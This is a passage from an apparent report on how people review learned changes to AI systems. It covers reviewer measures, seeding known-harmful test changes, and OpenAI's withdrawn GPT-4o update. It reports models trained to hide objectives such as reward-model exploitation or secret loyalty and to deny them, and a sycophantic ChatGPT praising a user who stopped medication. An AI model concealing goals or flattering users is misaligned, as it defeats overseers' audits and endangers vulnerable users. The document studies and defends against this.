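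*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, whereas links to sources encouraged them to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. It also cites evidence that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking a suggestion easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. This supports including in a change record the exact source passage and a list of consequences that a reviewer can check one by one, but a fluent paragraph on why the change makes sense may do more harm than good.

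**Predicting the effects first.** Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers should form a specific suspicion before they read an explanation. In the invented hospital, a reviewer could list the expected effects of putting torvamine in Group B, such as a warning about opioids, then check the consequence diff for anything not on the list. The permission for patients with kidney disease would be harder to overlook because the reviewer would not have listed it. The AskALCF team did something similar when it wrote down which diagnoses a change should alter before testing it. None of the experiments above tested whether predicting the effects helps people catch harmful changes.

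**Different kinds of expert.** People who understand the model may not know enough about the subject. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a pattern is spurious takes knowledge of the subject, and doctors recognised the danger in the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. People who know the subject may misread the charts, as even the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study often did. It makes sense to have one person check what the record means and another check whether it is true. The studies support this only indirectly, since none compared a mixed team with a team with only one kind of expert.

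**Arguing for rejection.** A team can also name one person to make the case against each high-risk change. In the explanation studies, a general warning that something might be wrong did little unless people could test it, which suggests that this person should propose a specific fault and a way to check for it. For the asthma rule, they might say, "These patients survive because they get intensive care, so compare patients who received the same care." The experiments did not test this role, and if the same person objects to every change, colleagues may learn to ignore the objections.

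**Written reasons.** A written reason helps later reviewers understand a decision, but writing it does not guarantee careful thought. Kaur and colleagues asked survey participants to explain their deployment ratings, partly to make them think critically. Many relied on intuition or on how convincing the charts looked, and some invented stories to justify what they saw. One person used a scrambled chart to explain why an educated, married person would have a high income. Adebayo and colleagues also asked for reasons, and people still failed to reject the flawed models.

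Everyone in these studies had to give a reason, so the studies can't show whether people would have done worse without giving one. They do suggest that a reviewer's reason should have to say more than "looks reasonable". On a more demanding form, the reviewer would identify the passage that supports the change and describe what evidence would have led them to reject it.

### What access to data and internals adds

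A reviewer may need more than explanations to find a behaviour that a model hides. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, trained it to conceal this, and then gave human teams different kinds of access to it. Kocher and colleagues later tested their word lists on a model with the same sort of hidden objective.

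Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, examining features with sparse autoencoders, and trying to provoke revealing answers.

This is encouraging evidence that people can find a hidden objective if they have enough access. But the successful teams had both the data and the internals, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Because the other group had only one team, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

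In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested access to internals on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny having them. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers varied its other tools. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

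With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. With this tool, another language model wrote many varied openings, and the hidden model continued them as plain text rather than in chat.

Tools that used the models' internals helped much less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model, and one method meant to steer models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

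Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools gave useful evidence that the agent failed to use. It sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate relevant results from noise, or didn't work out what the evidence meant. People reading a long list of features could have the same difficulties, although the experiment doesn't show how often. It used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might do better with the same tools.

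AuditBench did not include a tool for searching the training data, so its results don't rule out that the data helped Marks and colleagues' teams more than the model's internals did. When a developer retrains a network, giving reviewers a way to search the new data is probably worthwhile. It would also let them check whether a suspicious feature has an obvious source in that data.

Both experiments used planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether tools that help find these would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

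### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* sets in when people have to approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it among users of Claude Code, a programming agent that at the time asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic measured the problem in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers did coding work in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not for what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

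An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 it let through, so adding a human reviewer after the automated check would have caught very little in this experiment.

These figures warrant caution. Anthropic used them to justify making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The dangerous command was also rare, so the prevalence effect may explain some of the misses. People who approve everything quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests, which would make long sessions look more tiring than they are. Even so, the miss rate was so high that these problems are unlikely to account for all of it.

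**Small batches.** Reviewers could work in shorter sessions. If fatigue caused the whole difference between early and late requests, stopping well before 50 requests would roughly triple the share of dangerous commands that people refuse. They would still approve about 83%, so short sessions are easy to try but far from sufficient. Splitting the material into smaller parts may not help at all, just as showing half the items at a time didn't help in the letter searches.

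**Fewer, more meaningful decisions.** Anthropic found that users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. This doesn't show that they are better at noticing danger in plans, because they may reject a plan when they dislike the approach.

A review tool could group related learned changes so that the reviewer can judge their combined effect. For example, it could show ten new links about one drug together, with a single list of the permissions they would add. The reviewer should still be able to reject one link and accept the others, because a harmful link can easily pass as part of a sensible group.

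**Automatic screening.** Software can handle routine cases so people see fewer of them. Anthropic's check works by recognising dangerous actions, and a program can often recognise a command that deletes a database. A false association, such as NELL's entry for internet cookies, may contain nothing that looks dangerous, so the 89% figure is no guide to how many such errors a program would catch. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on.

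Automation can also reinforce a tired reviewer's habits. The optional setting in memorywire automatically approves a type of change after a person has made enough consistent decisions about it. If the person approved those changes without reading them, the setting would continue to approve changes of that type unread. A team should closely check a sample of the earlier approvals before turning on such a setting.

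Most of the other practices take time, which is a problem for reviewers who are already overloaded. If predicting the effects, judging without the confidence score and writing a proper reason raised the time per change from two minutes to six, the invented company's reviewers could read only 300 changes a week instead of 900. They would do better to use the full procedure only for changes that could injure somebody or would be hard to undo, and a shorter one for the rest.

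## Measuring how well the review works

The acceptance rate, the share of changes that reviewers accept, is the easiest figure to collect about a review gate, but it is a poor guide to how well the reviewers work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are harmful, and reviewers accept 900. They may have rejected exactly the 100 harmful ones. But if they barely read the changes and rejected 100 at random, they accepted about 90 harmful ones. Meta's 90% acceptance rate for its agent's updates is hard to interpret for this reason.

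Regulators face the same problem. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), tests of compliance will probably range from simple checklists to experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer exists and has the power to reject a change. Finding out whether the reviewer notices harmful changes takes more expertise, because it requires testing the reviewer on changes already known to be harmful or harmless.

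### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A reviewer flags a change by rejecting it or holding it for a closer look. Their *hit rate* is the share of harmful changes they flag, and their *miss rate* is the share of harmful changes they accept, so the two add up to 100%. Their *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless changes they flag. A hit rate means little by itself, because a reviewer who flags every change has a hit rate of 100%.

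Both rates depend on how well the reviewer can tell harmful changes from harmless ones, and on how suspicious a change has to look before they flag it. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, separates the two. It assumes that harmless changes vary in how suspicious they look, following a bell curve around some average, and that harmful changes vary in the same way around a higher average. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages in standard deviations:

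d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%. Suppose a reviewer, Ana, flags 80% of harmful changes and 10% of harmless ones. Her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Somebody who flags at random has a d′ of 0.

The reviewer's threshold, or *criterion*, is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

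A higher c means that the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging a change. Ben, another invented reviewer, is as good as Ana at telling the changes apart but has a much higher threshold. Here is how they would do on 1,000 changes, ten of them harmful:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 42% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Threshold, c | 0.2 | 1.3 |
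| Harmful changes flagged, of 10 | 8 | about 4 |
| Harmless changes flagged, of 990 | 99 | about 10 |
| Changes accepted, of 1,000 | 893 | about 986 |

Only 8 of Ana's 107 flags, or 7.5%, are for harmful changes. The share is low because the queue contains 99 harmless changes for every harmful one, not because her judgement is poor. If a person needs ten minutes to settle each flag, all 107 take nearly 18 hours. Her review reduces the share of harmful changes from 1% in the queue to 0.2% among those she accepts.

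Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would rank these reviewers backwards. Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben 98%.

Whether Ana's threshold is better than Ben's depends on what mistakes cost. She catches about four more harmful changes than he does but raises about 89 more false alarms, so hers is better if a miss does more harm than about 23 false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general formula for the best threshold. Counting only the costs of mistakes, a reviewer should flag a change when the evidence is at least this many times as likely for a harmful change as for a harmless one:

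(harmless changes ÷ harmful changes) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In Ana's queue the first part is 99. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the result is 1, and a reviewer with her sensitivity should flag about 86% of harmful changes and 14% of harmless ones. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the result is 9.9, and the same reviewer should flag about 49% of harmful changes and 1.6% of harmless ones. So it can be right for reviewers to demand more evidence when harm is rare, but it is a mistake when the harm is serious.

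The formula for d′ needs a correction for small samples. If Ana flags ten out of ten known harmful changes, her hit rate is 100% and z(100%) is infinite. The usual solution is to add 0.5 to the number she flagged and 1 to the total, which gives 10.5/11, or 95%, and to do the same for her false alarms. The result is still a rough estimate, so it is better to combine several test sessions.

### Studies of oversight that use these measures

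*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI. Two experiments from 2026 show what this approach can reveal that accuracy scores don't, though neither involved changes in what an AI system had learned.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. One group worked alone, another got an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and a third got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. However, compared with people who worked alone, those with recommendations accepted themes on weaker evidence, while those with only the tools had about the same threshold.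 Judging whether words share a theme is fairly similar to judging whether an association is real, so reviewers who see a system's recommendation might also accept weaker associations without any change in their accuracy.

People who knew more about this kind of task were more sensitive but did not have a different threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. Their participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, which is limited support for a claim about experts, but the result gives teams a reason to measure experienced reviewers too.

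In the other experiment, the overseers were language models. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They varied only how they labelled the evidence and how much detail they gave about the checks behind each recommendation. The models wrongly rejected 39% of the good recommendations when given no account of the checks and 60% when given a detailed one. They caught at least 99% of the bad ones throughout. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the models became more inclined to reject recommendations, three of them much more than the other two. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, measured by d′, was 2.4 without an account and 2.7 with a detailed one.

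Chen and colleagues also compared the harm from misses and false alarms. If half of 1,000 recommendations are bad, the detailed account prevents about seven misses and adds about 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% are bad, as in Ana's queue, the same rates mean a miss must be about 1,500 times as harmful. A result from a test in which half the items are harmful can therefore be a very poor guide to a real queue. The evidence of each fault was always visible in this experiment, so the hit rates don't show how well models would detect hidden faults.

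Knowing which quantity has changed helps a team choose a remedy. If reviewers' thresholds are too high, the team can change its instructions about when to flag. If their sensitivity is low, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that they may lack the relevant information, or may have it and fail to notice it. Training won't help a reviewer whose change record lacks the consequence diff.

### Planting known harmful changes

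*Seeding* means slipping changes the team knows are harmful into the ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewers flag. Airports have done this for years with *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed rules for these systems. Officers must get no hint that a fake is coming. If the system uses prepared images of whole bags, its library must be large enough that officers are unlikely to see the same image twice within 12 months. Officers log in with a personal identifier, the system keeps each person's results for at least a year, and only authorised people can manage it.

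The system must show a message whenever an officer catches a fake, misses one, or reports a threat in a bag without one. It doesn't have to show one when an officer correctly passes a harmless bag. Leaving that message out may be useful, since Caruso and colleagues found that such messages make people more reluctant to report a target.

**Making the fakes realistic.** Officers may recognise a fake by its appearance without searching the bag properly. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 airport security officers rate 600 images containing fakes. The officers rated 34% as unrealistic. In some, the fake seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Of the fakes in bags, 8% looked unrealistic, compared with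 65% of those among loose items in a tray.

Officers at that airport caught 88% of the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the officers would catch a smaller share of real threats, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. They consider the figure more useful for comparing officers, since those who catch more fakes also do better in a certification test. The share of seeded changes that reviewers catch probably has the same bias, so a team should expect them to catch a smaller share of real problems.

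The best source of realistic seeds is the system's own past mistakes. A team can take harmful changes that reviewers missed or caught and replace the concepts with similar ones. It can also introduce a small error into a genuine proposal. The torvamine link would be a good seed, because it comes with a real passage and the only fault is that "like" became "is a". The program that writes ordinary change records should also write the seeds' records, so that reviewers can't recognize seeds by their format. To check for other clues, the team can ask people outside the review to pick out the seeds from a mixed batch. If they can do so without judging the content, the seeds still differ from genuine proposals in some other way.

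Some seeds should go where reviewers don't expect problems. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more fakes in bags, where they look realistic, but still placing some among the loose items so that officers keep checking those trays.

If a reviewer misses a seed (a harmful change planted as a test), the change is approved and could take effect, unlike a fake gun in airport screening, which exists only on the screen. The team therefore needs a list of seeds that reviewers can't see, and a program that removes every listed seed after the decision and before the change takes effect. The program should also search each new accepted version for the seeds' content, in case a seed has been merged with a genuine entry.

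Removing seeds at the gate is too late if the system uses changes before anyone reviews them, as Plant Memory does when it ranks the causes of a failure. Seeds for such a system should be in a separate store that only the review tool reads. Anything that learns from reviewers' decisions should also exclude their decisions on seeds. If memorywire's optional setting counted approvals of seeds, it could start to approve similar harmful changes automatically.

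Automatic screening can keep seeds from reaching reviewers. Under the European Commission's rules, software that clears simple images may not clear the fakes, so a person always sees them. A team that wants to measure its reviewers should likewise make sure that they see every seed. It should preferably use seeds that the automatic check would have missed, since those are the harmful changes reviewers would see in practice. To measure the whole process, including the automatic check, the team should run the seeds through every step.

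If a reviewer flags 8 of 10 seeds, their true hit rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%. If they flag 40 of 50, the range narrows to about 67% to 89%. Reading 50 seeds takes 100 minutes at two minutes each, but writing 50 good ones takes much longer, so small teams may have to combine results over months or across reviewers.

To estimate the false-alarm rate, which seeds don't provide, the team can have somebody check the ordinary changes that reviewers flagged, count the harmless ones, and divide by the total number of ordinary changes. The estimate is close enough unless harmful changes are common.

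The hit rate applies only to the kinds of harm the team thought to seed, and only while seeding continues, because seeding can itself improve detection.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

A team can also estimate the number of harmful changes without planting any by having two people review the same queue independently. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count wild animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in the next catch have marks.

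Suppose Carla finds 12 harmful changes and Dev finds 10, with 8 in common. Dev found 8 of Carla's 12, which suggests that he finds about two thirds of harmful changes. If his 10 are two thirds of the total, the total is 15:

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 of an estimated 15, so about one remains. With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If they had found only six in common, the estimated total would be 20, of which they would have found 16.

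The calculation assumes that Dev is equally likely to find a harmful change whether or not Carla found it. In practice, everyone notices some harmful changes and nobody notices others. Suppose the queue also contained ten well-written falsehoods that neither reviewer knew enough to recognise. The estimate would still be 15, but the true total would be 25.

Software engineers have used this method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a program or its design. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that the method's assumptions don't fully hold for software inspections and that it underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared several versions and found none accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. It recommends a version that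 allows some faults to be harder to find than others. A later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, noted that researchers had mostly evaluated the method and that more experience of using it was needed. Most review gates can hardly spare a second reviewer, so their estimates are best read as a minimum.

False alarms instead make the estimate too high. If two of the changes that only Carla flagged turn out to be harmless, her count falls to 10 and the estimated total to 12.5. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, while studying the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They had a complete list of the times parts of the proof used parts from other files, and compared it with the results of a simple text search, 18%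 of which were false. Combining the two gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number. They point out that when one list is perfect, the estimate always equals the true number divided by the share of the other list's finds that are real. A team should therefore confirm that each flagged change is harmful before counting the overlap.

Seeds can show whether reviewers tend to miss the same problems. If Carla and Dev each miss 10 of 50 seeds, and their mistakes are independent, they should have about two misses in common (20% of 20% of 50). If they have seven in common, their combined miss rate is 14% instead of 4%, and the two-reviewer estimate is probably also too low for real changes.

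### Agreement between reviewers

Many projects report how often their reviewers agree. They usually adjust for the agreement that would occur by chance, with a statistic called *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people agree on 85% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70.

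*The WoW* (Sun, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.70 for agreement among 16 experts who reviewed a graph of 76,364 educational concepts. A language model first scored every concept, relation and link to source material. The lowest-scoring entries were deleted, and the experts reviewed the remaining entries that looked risky, plus a random 5% of the low-risk ones. At least two experts from the same field judged each risky entry independently. The kappa was measured in a practice round of 100 entries, after the experts had trained on the guidelines, so agreement in the real review may have been higher or lower.

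Kappa is hard to interpret when reviewers rarely flag anything. If two reviewers each flag 5% of changes at random, they will agree on 90.5% of changes by chance. Actual agreement of 95% then gives a kappa of only 0.47.

A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer is bad at the job. Ana and Ben are equally good at telling harmful changes from harmless ones, but Ana flags 107 changes and Ben flags 14. Even if Ana flagged all 14 of Ben's, their kappa would be only 0.21, so they need to agree on when to flag a change.

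High agreement between reviewers can be more misleading than low agreement. If two reviewers flag the same 30 harmless changes for clumsy wording and accept all ten harmful ones, they agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) but catch none of the harmful changes (a hit rate of zero). In Sun and colleagues' review, a three-member panel settled disagreements, and the lead expert decided the major cases that remained. This process can correct an error that one expert made and another caught, but if both experts approve the same false link, there is no disagreement to settle and the link stays in the graph.

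## Who decides, and what happens after acceptance

Noticing a harmful change doesn't stop it unless the people who decide act on the warning. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, although some of its testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the decision to release the update in unusual detail, though it is the company's own account.

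### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

For an update like the April one, OpenAI's developers test many small training changes separately, combine them in one model, and evaluate that model before launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

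One of the changes added a *reward signal*, a score that training uses to make some answers more likely and others less likely. It was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. A user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w, the totals are:

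honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Above that, training rewards flattery more, even though the main signal still gives the honest answer a higher score.

The combined model then went through four kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations measured its mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of questions.
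- Expert testers talked with it and judged whether it behaved as intended. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block the launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

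The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Nobody had told the expert testers to look for it either. Some of them were concerned about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it counted thumbs-ups and training had already rewarded the model for the kind of answer that gets them. The test was not independent of the new training signal, just as the two NELL components that agreed about persistent cookies were not independent of each other.

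OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

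In the meantime, users had reported alarming answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to train the model away from sycophancy, and to give people more control over ChatGPT's personality. The longer account, published on 2 May, added changes to the review itself:

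- OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- Launch reviews would include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some users would be able to volunteer for an early "alpha" test.
- The company would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more carefully whether models follow its Model Spec. That document, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, already told them not to be sycophantic.
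- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In July 2025, four former US government technologists checked on these promises for Georgetown Law. They found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged independent verification. They wrote less than three months after the promises, so their findings provide little evidence of how OpenAI reviewed later models.

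Outsiders can check some of the promises more easily than others. If OpenAI publishes sycophancy scores for a new model, readers can tell that it ran the test. Its promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is harder to verify. The best evidence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed despite good scores because its testers were uneasy.

### Who may block a change

OpenAI writes "we decided to launch" but doesn't name the person or group responsible. Georgetown Law asks what the approval process was and who was accountable for authorising the release. Before a team reviews a change, it should decide how changes are approved, who is accountable for authorising them, and who can block them.

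At OpenAI, a failed safety evaluation could block a launch, but the testers' unease was one consideration among many. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before release, nearly all of them favourable. AI researchers spend much of their time improving measurable scores, so they can easily come to believe that the scores cover everything important. But Lambert, who works on this kind of training, also explains that relying on impressions feels risky because models often seem odd before release, and it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them.

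An objection can justify a delay even if it is probably mistaken. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault that the usual scores can't detect, and testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they object to 30 faulty ones and about 143 sound ones. An update they object to therefore has a 17% chance of being faulty, compared with about 2% for one they don't object to.

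Suppose also that releasing a faulty update does ten times as much harm as needlessly holding a sound one. The company should then hold any update with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being faulty. That includes every update that testers object to, even though about five out of six of those are sound.

More good scores don't reduce the 17% if a faulty update would have earned the same scores. To reduce it, somebody has to test for the suspected fault. For GPT-4o, testers could have given the old and new versions the same messages from users with bad plans or false beliefs and counted how often each version agreed. Anthropic has suggested that model diffing might also have given a warning.

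The person who wants to release the change should answer each objection in writing, stating the suspected fault, the test that could reveal it, and the result. "Users preferred the new version" would not adequately answer a complaint about tone, since people may prefer flattery. If a tester can only describe the fault as "slightly off", the team can ask for examples and have other people compare them with the old version's answers.

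A reviewer's power to block changes needs a limit, or one person could stop all releases. One workable rule lets any reviewer hold a change for a week. A named approver must then extend the hold, reject the change, or overrule the objection and sign a statement of the reasons.

The team that built a change should present the evidence for it, because they know it best, but someone else should decide whether to approve it. The team has spent weeks on the change and probably chose many of the measures that make it look good. In a small company, the approver could be a developer who worked on something else. The same rule makes sense for agents that write their own memories or instructions, and Tayebati and colleagues followed it in their experiment.

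An approver who works for the company may share its interest in an early launch. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and given them "employee-like access" to its models. This access helps evaluators find problems, but it doesn't by itself let them stop a release.

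Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US government to have that power over both public releases and internal use, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that the government should have it but expects disputed judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is not advanced enough to settle them. A company's own approver also has to make judgement calls that the science cannot settle.

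### Releasing quickly or waiting

After the rollback, OpenAI still argued that evaluations can't catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle problems, such as changes in tone. Its response shows how quickly a developer can correct a fault after release. The company recognised the fault two days after completing the rollout, and two days after that nearly everyone had the old version back.

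Waiting also delays improvements. Lambert raises the possibility that the withdrawn model was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Long delays may lead developers to put more changes into each release, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

Quick correction works only if people notice the fault soon and restoring the old version undoes most of the harm. The April update was so flattering that users noticed almost immediately. Georgetown Law cites experts who warn that more skilful sycophancy would be harder to detect. People who enjoy the flattery may also click thumbs-up, so user feedback could make the fault look like an improvement.

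The number of people who receive an update matters too. OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If a faulty update persuaded only one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous, that would be 5,000 people in a week, and restoring the old model wouldn't undo what they did. A trial with 1% of users would reduce the number to 50.

The choice therefore depends on the change. In the invented hospital, somebody will soon notice a wrong closing time for the canteen. But a mistake about a sedative could go unnoticed until it injures a patient, so the hospital should finish reviewing that change first.

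### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The company calls this waiting period an experiment.

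The purpose is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), Amodei thinks even a short delay prevents a new model from starting immediately on the next generation, and may lengthen the wait over time.

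The 14 days are therefore a minimum wait, and the commitment that Häggström quotes does not require the model to pass a review before they end. The wait could still give reviewers time to work, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's staff can use the model for safety and security research during that time.

Forecasters expect the speed limit to have a small effect. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait for each new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly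 less capable. These figures are all very uncertain.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The Straits Times describes the difference as a sign of commercial pressure on Anthropic. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop building such models, whatever its competitors do. Lifland would also prefer a much longer delay but thinks the experiment is useful practice.

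While reviewers examine a candidate model, people can keep using the last accepted version, so the delay only makes them wait for any improvements in the new one.

Anthropic has also imposed delays that depend on results. Johnson reports that it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. It also restricted employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This kind of delay is closer to a review than a fixed wait is, because somebody has to decide that the model is ready. A team holding a learned change for review could set both a minimum wait, so that nobody rushes the tests, and a condition for ending the hold, so that the change doesn't go live just because time is up.

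### Release after approval

An accepted change needs a version number, even if it adds only one link to a graph. Without one, a user who saved a harmful answer might not be able to tell which model wrote it. Lambert complains that OpenAI gave the April update no official identifier, so people writing about it had to invent a name. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes contained too little information.

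The *decision log* links the version number to the change record, the test results, the objections and their answers, and the approver's name. It should also record what the approver expected the change to do and which risks remained, so that later reviewers can compare those expectations with what happened.

Suppose the invented hospital finds a good trial of torvamine. The trial supports adding the drug to the Group B sedatives, but it included nobody with kidney disease. The reviewers accept the link with an exception for those patients, and the hospital tries it on one ward for two weeks. Each risk in the log has its own check and its own condition for rollback:

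| Risk named in review | What the hospital checks | When it restores the old version |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ignores the exception for kidney disease | Every answer about torvamine for these patients | After one answer that allows the full dose |
| The assistant leaves out the warning about opioids | A saved test question, asked every morning | After one answer without the warning |
| Nurses repeat a dose for patients who should see a doctor first | A pharmacist's review of every repeated dose | After one unsafe dose that followed the assistant's advice |

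The hospital should agree on these conditions before the release. Otherwise, people who have waited months for the change may dismiss the first bad answer as bad luck.

A trial on one ward can miss rare faults. If nurses ask 200 questions about torvamine and one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance that the trial includes at least one dangerous answer is only 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Even a large trial can miss a fault if nobody measures the right thing, as OpenAI's A/B test showed.

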